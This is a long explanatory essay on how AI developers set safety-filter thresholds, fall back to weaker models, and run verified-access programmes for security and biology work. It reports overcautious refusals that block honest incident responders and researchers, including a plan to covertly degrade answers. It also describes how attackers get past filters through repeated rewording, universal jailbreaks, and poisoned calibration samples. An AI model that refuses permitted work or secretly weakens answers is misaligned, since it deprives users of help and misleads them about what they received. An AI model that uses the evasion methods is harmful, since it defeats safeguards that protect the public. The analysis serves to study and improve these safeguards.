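| 0.9 | 0.002% | 1% | 50% |

Among general users, 1,000 honest requests and 931 attacks score above 0.5, so a request in that range has a 48% chance of being an attack. Among responders, 3,000 honest requests and 19 attacks score above 0.5, so the chance is about 0.6%. A developer that treated these scores the same way in both groups would be far too suspicious of responders.

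Correcting this requires both confirmed attacks and honest requests from each group, and a small profession may have almost none. Classifiers' probabilities are often inaccurate even when users aren't divided into groups. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares filters by expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability a classifier gives and how often it is right. Some of the best classifiers gave unreliable probabilities, and the smallest average gap, from the study's own model, was almost nine percentage points. But under the cost rule, a developer might need to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

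Good calibration also doesn't guarantee equal block rates across groups. If one group contains a higher proportion of attackers, even a perfectly calibrated filter will usually block a higher proportion of its honest members.

### Capping the block rate

Neyman-Pearson classification puts a limit on one kind of error and then minimises the other. For a safety filter, the developer can choose a maximum block rate α and look for the filter that solves

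minimise P(allow | harmful), subject to P(block | honest) ≤ α

*The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition* (2009) gives the usual way to estimate these rates, by counting errors separately among the honest and harmful examples in a labelled sample. This method doesn't require an estimate of the base rate, but somebody still has to choose α based on how bad each kind of error is.

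Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits. For example, the model could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of WildChat's longer conversations with the classifiers than without them. None of the limits was specific to a profession. Adding one that was, such as "refuse no more than 1% of honest questions from incident responders", would require a labelled sample from responders but no new method.

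A low false-positive rate on one sample doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 35.3% of harmless responses, depending on the test set. Llama Guard 3 is an older model, but this variation shows why a developer has to check the limit using requests from the group it wants to protect.

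Conformal calibration turns a sample of honest requests into a threshold with a guarantee. The developer scores *n* honest requests from the group that it did not use in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 requests and a limit of 1%, *k* is 990, and the filter blocks anything that scores above the 990th-lowest score. A new honest request is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 positions among the old ones, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being blocked. The method needs at least 99 requests for a limit of 1% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

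This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the sampled requests and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With exactly 999 requests and a limit of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the developer's threshold will block more than 0.1% of honest requests.

Distribution-free risk control extends this method and can give a stronger guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes the procedure: the developer tries thresholds on held-out data and keeps the most permissive one that passes a statistical test. The true error then stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this requires about 3,000 honest requests with no blocks, as in the sample-size rule for tests. Some filters are general-purpose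 models that give a verdict but no score, so for these the study certifies different versions of their instructions instead of thresholds.

Guaranteeing that few legitimate users are wrongly flagged usually lets more attacks through. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal calibration to phishing detection. With Claude Sonnet 4 producing the scores, the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged fell from 4% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, which doubled the number missed. The scores took only 10 or 11 different values, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

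The developer can also cap missed attacks and let the block rate rise, which is closer to the purpose of Anthropic's safety margin. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

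### One threshold or two

In the invented service, a single threshold of 0.5 blocks 4,000 honest requests. That is only 0.4% of honest traffic, but it includes 30% of responders' requests. Suppose the developer decides that the rate for responders must not exceed 1%. It can raise the threshold to 0.9 for everyone or only for responders:

| Threshold | Honest general requests blocked | Honest responders' requests blocked | Attacks missed |
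|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.5 for general users, 0.9 for responders | 1,000 | 100 | 59 |
| The same, but every attacker poses as a responder | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |

Raising the threshold for everyone protects responders but lets through ten times as many attacks. Compared with a shared threshold of 0.5, separate thresholds avoid 2,900 wrongful blocks but miss nine more attacks. They therefore do less harm unless a missed attack is more than about 320 times as harmful as a wrongful block. If the group were virologists and the developer put that ratio at 10,000, minimising total harm would favour the stricter shared threshold. By capping the group's block rate, the developer would then be choosing to accept more risk for the sake of honest researchers.

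This calculation assumes that the service can reliably identify responders. If it infers who is a responder from what users write, attackers can write the same things. If they all do, the service misses 500 attacks, as many as with a threshold of 0.9 for everyone, and still blocks 1,000 honest general users who did not know what to write. If only a tenth of the attackers using general accounts do, the number of missed attacks still rises from 59 to about 103, and the break-even ratio drops from about 320 to about 55.

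Inference errors also harm honest responders. Suppose the service fails to recognise one in ten responders and applies the general threshold to their requests. If the block rate is 1% for recognised responders and 30% for the rest, the true rate for the whole group is 3.9%. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) makes the general point that meeting a limit for inferred groups doesn't guarantee meeting it for the real groups. If the inferred group is the right size but leaves out 10% of the real members, the true rate can exceed the measured one by up to ten percentage points.

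A looser threshold is much safer when users must prove they belong to a group than when the filter infers membership from their wording. Inferred membership is still useful in training and testing, where an attacker gains less from being counted as a responder.

### Why guarantees weaken when attackers adapt

A cap on missed attacks depends on future attacks resembling old ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to change tactics. New tactics don't directly affect a cap on wrongful blocks, which depends on honest users continuing to write as they did in the calibration sample.

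Attackers can often get past a filter by trial and error. The 2025 classifiers stopped about 95% of a varied set of attack attempts. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 60 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and one success doesn't provide everything needed to make a weapon. Still, a block rate measured on a fixed set of attacks can't show how well the filter will stop someone who keeps trying. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers working outside the paid programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for one of their intermediate systems.

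Showing honest users when and why the filter blocked them also helps attackers search for ways past it. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had at first hidden one of Fable 5's safeguards because visible safeguards have to be robust against probing. It said hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

When developers retrain the filter in response to new attacks, the scores of honest requests change too. The old threshold's guarantee then no longer holds, even if honest users haven't changed, and the developer has to recalibrate for each group. The honest requests themselves can also change, for example when a new kind of malware appears and responders start asking about it.

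Attackers can corrupt the calibration sample. Suppose the developer takes its 999 honest requests from live traffic and unknowingly includes ten disguised attacks that score higher than any of them. With a 1% limit on wrongful blocks, the threshold moves from the 990th honest score to the lowest attack score. The limit would still hold, but the filter would let through many more attacks. Practitioners can prevent this by supplying requests from their own past work.

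## Responding when a request remains doubtful

Some honest users and some attackers will send the same words, however well a developer trains a filter and sets its threshold. The cost rule covers only answering and blocking, but a developer also has several options in between.

| Response | What an honest user loses | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer, and the time it takes to find another source | Only a hint about what the filter blocks |
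| Fallback to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | What the weaker model offers, which the attacker could often have got by asking it directly |
| Partial answer that omits operational detail | The detail, which may be the part the user needed | Background, and a clearer idea of what to look for elsewhere |
| Clarifying question | Time, or the whole answer if nobody is there to reply | A full answer in exchange for a believable lie |
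| Full answer with later review of the account | Some privacy, and possibly the account if the reviewer makes a mistake | A full answer at least once |

### Asking first or checking afterwards

A clarifying question is useful when the missing information changes what the answer should contain. For example, knowing which operating system an infected server runs lets a model give an incident responder a shorter and better answer. Asking why the user wants to know is much less useful, because an intruder can claim to be a responder. Suppose one asker in 100 is an attacker, and 95% of honest users and 80% of attackers give a convincing reply. If only those users get an answer, the share of attackers among them falls only from 1% to about 0.84%, and one honest user in 20 gets no answer. Asking for evidence, such as a copy of the malware, doesn't help much either, because the intruder has one too.

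Reviewing requests after answering them lets honest users keep the full answer, but the developer has to store what they wrote. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its private questions. A hospital with confidential logs might make the same decision. Review works best against attacks that take many requests over several days, because the developer can ban the account partway through. It works poorly when a single answer could complete a dangerous step.

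### Judging the answer instead of the user

In August 2025 OpenAI published safe-completion, a training method that teaches a model to give partial answers to many dual-use requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the need for an alternative to refusal training with an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained that way. The researchers asked o3 for the battery and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It gave the figures when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

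GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe-completion, did not give the figures even in response to the engineering version of the request. It directed the user to fire-safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit model with the numbers left blank.

The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples in which it consults a written safety policy and chooses between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, it generates replies and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. One grader scores how well a reply follows the policy (*s*) and another scores how helpful it is (*h*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

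*r* = *h* · *s*

In an example with invented scores, a detailed answer that seriously violates the policy has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the general principles and suggests licensed training has *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on crime to suit this method. The policy now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the prompt sought advice for wrongdoing. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters in one case. If the user says they want to blow up a building, the model should withhold even information that the policy would normally allow.

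Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion again made replies to dual-use prompts safer, though unsafe replies to malicious prompts about crime became slightly more common. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

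GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. About 14.7% of its unsafe replies to the biology prompts could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

It is less clear how much honest users gained. In the comparison between the two smaller models, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. The automated grading also measured helpfulness only for replies judged safe. If o3 gave a licensed pyrotechnician the full figures and the grader marked the reply unsafe, the average excluded that reply, so it can't show what the pyrotechnician lost when GPT-5 withheld the figures.

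Human reviewers also compared pairs of replies without this exclusion. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of pairs and o3's in 32%. They judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe, compared with 85% of o3's. But the reviewers were experienced in general office work and judged replies to other people's questions, so a pyrotechnician or virologist might have chosen differently. OpenAI also designed all of these tests of its own product.

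Judging the answer rather than the request makes a model less sensitive to wording, but doesn't help it distinguish a legitimate user from an adversary who needs the same detail. A partial answer gives both of them less than they asked for.

Safe-completion has not replaced blocking. OpenAI still runs classifiers on the later GPT-6 Astra that can stop an answer. Other developers' models also offer substitutes for what they withhold. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that 16 models carried out a safer alternative in 39% of their refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests a model refuses. That could help a wrongly blocked user find another route, but it wouldn't reduce wrongful blocks.

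### Describing a dangerous image

Partial answers are harder to get from models that read images. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 such models on pictures of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless, always with the prompt "Describe the image." It defines the ideal reply as one that describes the picture and warns about any harmful text without repeating it.

The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this for 12.9% of the 1,200 harmful images. The full-sized GPT-5 did it for 2.2%, and the GPT-5 family averaged 7.9%. OpenAI's models had moved from refusing these images to answering them, with very few responses in between. The older GPT-4.1 had refused 70.4%, while GPT-5 refused 2.8% and answered the rest directly.

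Whether this counts as a failure depends on the policy. Ren and colleagues want models to withhold the harmful text because repeating it spreads it. But repeating a harmful question is different from answering it, and a moderator or a worried parent may need the exact words. OpenAI's policy mainly covers replies that make harm easier, so it may have given GPT-5 little reason to withhold the exact words.

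The models' sensitivity to small changes is harder to defend. When the researchers translated the text in the harmful images into Chinese, GPT-5-Nano's rate of direct answers fell from about 86% to 62%. All the images showed only plain text, so the study doesn't show how models would handle a photograph of a wound or a laboratory bench.

### How fallback works in Claude models

Anthropic falls back to another model for many requests that its most capable public models won't answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four triggers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1: offensive cybersecurity, a large share of dual-use biology, distillation (attempts to extract a model's abilities to train another model), and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to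 the older Opus 4.8.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so an incident responder could trigger a fallback by attaching a log to a harmless question.

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or choose another model.

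Software that connects through the API gets no fallback unless its developer sets one up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and usually a short explanation. A developer can let Anthropic choose the substitute model or name up to three models to try in order. After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. If that model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

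Users of other companies' products may not learn about the switch. According to a reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on a code editor's forum, the editor still showed the request as Fable 5, and the switch appeared only in the usage and billing records.

Before launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests, on Fable 5. Fallback affected roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the combined score of 64.9 still put Fable 5 first, but was only 3.5% higher than the score for Opus 4.8 alone.

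Falling back to a weaker model that anyone can use gives an attacker almost no uplift, while an honest user still gets an answer. But that answer is of little use to someone who chose Fable because Opus couldn't do the job, such as a defender looking for a flaw that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers send that work to Opus.

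The weaker model may not answer either. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have their own safeguards, which send some requests to a less capable model and block others.

Anthropic also charges users for refused requests that involve biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, even if the model has produced no output. If a fallback model then answers, Anthropic charges for that too. It says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it measures few false positives in these categories. But it doesn't count blocks on dual-use research as false positives, so a virologist doing legitimate work can still be charged for refusals.

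Newer models still work this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the model automatically sends many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

### Disclosed and undisclosed limits

A user who knows that a filter has intervened can reword the request, try another model or appeal, but an attacker can use the same knowledge to search for a way past the filter. Anthropic's API gives the policy area behind a refusal but doesn't identify the words that triggered it. An honest user can therefore dispute the stated reason in an appeal, while an attacker gets less help in evading the filter.

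In June 2026 Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling the users affected. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the model's original system card. Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's activations, instead of having it refuse or fall back. It expected the affected traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anyone could read the policy in the 319-page card, but users couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer.

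In the system card, Anthropic said it limited this work because it didn't want to speed up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, and because its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company also cited national security, including the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips.

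Researchers were angry about both the limit and the secrecy. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House AI policy adviser, who called it "shockingly hostile". Critics worried that academics could not benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the limit itself, arguing that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier work and let everyone else use it.

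The stronger objection is to weakening answers in secret. An engineer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the filter interfered. Even people whose answers the filter never altered have to doubt them. A wrongful block therefore does more harm when it is hidden than when it is open. Secrecy also gives less protection against attackers who can check the answers, for example by running the code.

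Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and revised the system card, but it kept the restriction on the work itself. In a post reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company warned that the change would cause more false positives until it improved the classifiers. It asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button or, for API requests, an appeal form.

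That still seems a good exchange for users, because they can recognise and report a visible mistake.

### The wording of a refusal

Models often tell people that their requests are wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* analysed the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful prompts. Of the replies that withheld what the user wanted, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and only 6% cited the model's rules. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models studied, apologies fell from more than 90% of refusals by models released in early 2024 to at most 4% by early 2026.

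When a model refuses a doubtful request, it would be more accurate to explain that it can't verify who is asking than to object on moral grounds. A moral objection may suit someone who wants to hurt people, but for an honest virologist it would amount to an accusation that the developer doesn't know to be true. Explaining the verification problem would also give the virologist some idea of what to do next.

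The study didn't measure users' reactions, but it summarises two that did. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained the refusal or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. Both results favour partial answers, but users can like a reply that still lacks the information they need, such as how to clean a server after an incident.

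### Comparing the responses for one question

Suppose again that 1,000 people ask "how does this persistence mechanism work?" in a month, and ten of them are intruders. As before, *c* is the cost of refusing an honest user and *m* is the harm from fully answering an intruder. For each response, let *a* be the share of *c* that an honest user still bears and *b* the share of *m* that an intruder can still cause. The total cost is

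990 · *a* · *c* + 10 · *b* · *m*

The values of *a* and *b* below are invented. They assume that a partial answer explains how to find and remove the program but provides no code for installing one, and that review stops some intruders before they finish. The last four columns give the total cost in units of *c*:

| Response | *a* | *b* | *m* = 10*c* | *m* = 100*c* | *m* = 1,000*c* | *m* = 10,000*c* |
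|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, no review | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Full answer, later review | 0.02 | 0.7 | 90 | 720 | 7,020 | 70,020 |
| Clarifying question | 0.1 | 0.8 | 179 | 899 | 8,099 | 80,099 |
| Partial answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 208 | 298 | 1,198 | 10,198 |
| Fallback | 0.3 | 0.05 | 302 | 347 | 797 | 5,297 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Refusing does the least harm only when a missed attack is more than about 1,390 times as harmful as a wrongful block, compared with 99 times when the only alternative was a full answer. Answering with later review does the least harm at ratios between about 7 and 30, a partial answer between about 30 and 200, and fallback between about 200 and 1,390. The clarifying question never does the least harm, because most intruders can get past it by lying.

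These results are sensitive to the invented values. If the responder needs the detail that the partial answer omits, *a* might be 0.8 instead of 0.2, and fallback would be better than a partial answer at every ratio. If intruders could get the same help by asking the weaker model directly, *b* for fallback would be zero, and fallback would be better than refusal however harmful the attack. But if the weaker model's filter also blocks the question, the responder still gets a refusal, after a longer wait.

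## Verifying who the user is

All of those responses treat the incident responder and the intruder alike, because both send the same words. To treat them differently, the developer needs information that isn't in the request. Under verified access, users prove their identity, affiliation or purpose, and the developer loosens the filter for them.

### Why a credential outweighs a claim

A user's typed claim to be a penetration tester is weak evidence, and in the cyber defence competition such claims were even associated with more refusals. An entry in a public register of certified testers is much stronger evidence, because it would be far harder for an attacker to get than for a tester.

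The economist Michael Spence made this argument about job applicants in 1973. Suppose employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but productive people find studying easier. A degree can then identify them even if they learned nothing useful, because for other people it isn't worth the effort. Economists call this signalling. Let *v* be the value of looser access and *k* the cost of getting a credential, with *h* for honest users and *a* for attackers. The credential separates the two groups if

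*k*ₕ < *v*ₕ and *k*ₐ > *v*ₐ

A fee is a poor way to tell legitimate users from attackers because it is the same for both, and an attacker who hopes to extort $1 million from a hospital will pay more than a student can. A professional certificate works better because a working penetration tester already has one and only has to send it in, while an attacker would have to take the exam, forge the result or steal someone's account.

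Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, either of which an attacker could fake in a few minutes, usually isn't enough.

A passport shows who someone is and a security certificate shows skill, but only something like a signed contract shows that a tester has permission to attack a particular system. Checking passports can still deter misuse, because the developer could give an abuser's name to the police. That deterrent is weak against attackers whose own government won't prosecute them, and an intelligence service can give its agents genuine passports in false names.

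### What happens to people who don't pass

Suppose one in 1,000 sensitive requests is hostile, and 80% of honest users but only 1% of attackers pass verification. If each user sends one request, a million requests divide like this:

| | Honest | Hostile | Odds of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 999,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Verified | 799,200 | 10 | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Unverified | 199,800 | 990 | About 1 in 200 |

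Passing verification divides the odds that a user is hostile by 80, the ratio of the honest users' pass rate to the hostile users'. In the earlier example of a clarifying question, a convincing reply divided the odds by only about 1.2. But the odds rise about fivefold for everyone who doesn't pass verification, including honest users whose behavior hasn't changed.

Whether verification hurts unverified honest users depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a wrongful block. If it is 10,000 times as harmful, a developer without verification should block everyone under the cost rule. With verification, the developer can answer 799,200 honest requests while missing ten attacks, and unverified users are no worse off than before. If the ratio is 500, a developer without verification should answer everyone, and one with verification should block the unverified group. Blocking that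 group stops 990 attacks and reduces total harm, but 199,800 honest people lose the answers they used to get. This happens at any ratio between about 200 and 1,000.

The problem gets worse as more professionals verify. If 95% of honest users pass verification instead of 80%, the share of unverified users who are hostile rises to about 1 in 50.

A missing credential counts against a user only where most honest users could have got one. Honest tenants can't prove that they need to open a lock, so an unverified question about locks is no more suspicious after a verification programme starts than before. A developer therefore has to estimate how likely an honest user is to have a credential for each subject, and shouldn't treat "unverified" as a general mark against an account.

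The pass rates in this example are invented. The developers don't give real ones in their descriptions of their programmes, and the rate for attackers would be very hard to measure because attackers who pass look like honest users.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because restrictions had hindered honest security work, according to the company's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

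In April, OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access tiers differed in May. A user asked for code demonstrating a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Either the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or the filter flagged the chat, while the version for verified users wrote the code. When the user asked to run it against a live website, the verified version declined and offered a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built a tool for the task and tried it on a local test system.

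Since August OpenAI has run the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and comes with specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest, a model of the same name, on November 5. Even Red members need further approval to use it.

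The company also measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
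| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference because it removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. For requests like these, a developer that wants to help verified users has to train a different model as well. The test consists of offensive work that Blue isn't meant to cover, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. OpenAI's post has no comparable figure for incident response or malware analysis, where Blue ought to help most.

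By late November, according to OpenAI, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where the standard safeguards still applied to anyone without Red.

### Anthropic's programmes for security work

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview, its strongest model for security work at the time, to about 50 partner organisations it had selected itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a wider release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

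Its Cyber Verification Program takes applications instead. The programme used to have a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6 it has had three, which also cover the stronger Mythos models:

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
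| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes their security work. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls its own devices and network connections. A testing firm also needs one proof in its own name, such as accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit for discovering a listed vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can send several weaker ones together: a business registration at least a year old, offensive security certificates held by two of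 its testers, and something like a redacted test report from the past year.

That last item comes closest to proving permission, but it covers a past job. For future tests, in-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each one in advance, and Anthropic has to take their word for it.

The rules fit some incident responders badly. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that works for clients needs a second approval, which takes about a week and requires the firm to explain how its service works and name a company officer who will sign off. A hospital under attack may well call in an outside firm, and if that firm has only the first approval, it would break the programme's terms by using its less restricted access for the hospital.

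### Programmes for biologists

BioTIER's middle set contains questions that models should answer only for verified researchers. This requires a way to verify researchers, which two developers have started to build.

Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme offers Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants when it released Mythos 5.1, but researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Cybersecurity approval leaves the biology filter unchanged.

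OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is narrower. It is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and they request an application through their account representative. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though the models still block anything associated with making weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

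For clinicians, Anthropic has relied more on loosening the filter for everyone. Its August change to Fable 5 let more clinical questions through without verifying who sent them. This is simpler for doctors than applying to a programme, and it also helps patients who ask the same questions.

### What is known about results

Most public information on results comes from the companies that run the programmes. In April OpenAI said it planned to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that, by Anthropic's account, partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Such numbers suggest that trusted users do useful work with looser limits, but they don't show how many honest applicants failed verification or whether any attacker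 passed.

Jared Atkinson, an approved user and chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's launch post that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to finish over weeks of occasional attempts. He was comparing models as well as levels of access, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier get access to it while they wait. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individuals affected and apologised. Those individuals had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

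Approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic warns that they may see refusals of work their tier allows, and OpenAI warns that safeguards can still apply even with Red. Some blocks are setup problems. Daybreak is off by default, so an administrator may have to enable it before the user can turn it on. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its seat limit for the higher tiers loses programme access in every workspace until it returns to the limit. A firm that hurriedly adds people during an intrusion could therefore lose access for its whole team.

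Other blocks come from the policy. In May, OpenAI said it would let approved users analyse malware but would keep blocking malicious activities, including persistence. A filter could therefore still block an approved responder who asks how a persistence mechanism works, because the question could be classed as either malware analysis or persistence.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of Illumio, a security vendor, as saying that Daybreak Blue "fixes the gap" that left responders to Hugging Face's breach without frontier models. It might do so for a team that already has approval when an attack begins. A team that applies during the attack would wait two days even if Anthropic met its target for the fastest tier. Approval from one developer also doesn't change another's filter, so a security team has to apply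 to each company whose models it might need.

### Who is left out

Individuals can join only the lowest tier of either cybersecurity programme. An independent penetration tester with a signed contract may have better proof of permission than an employee of a large firm, but Red Team Access and Daybreak Red accept only organisations. OpenAI also applies its standard safeguards to individuals using its newest models.

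Even the lowest tier costs money. Anthropic's programme isn't available on the Free plan. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to have a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. Someone learning security at home, with no employer or budget, is likely to have none of the credentials but still need answers about exploits.

Large organisations got access early. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up by April. Eight are banks or investment firms, most of the others sell technology or security, and none is a hospital. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer money to widen access. *Daybreak*, from OpenAI, advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million for open-source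 security. Credits help a small organisation that could pass the checks but can't afford the model, though they don't help someone who has no credential.

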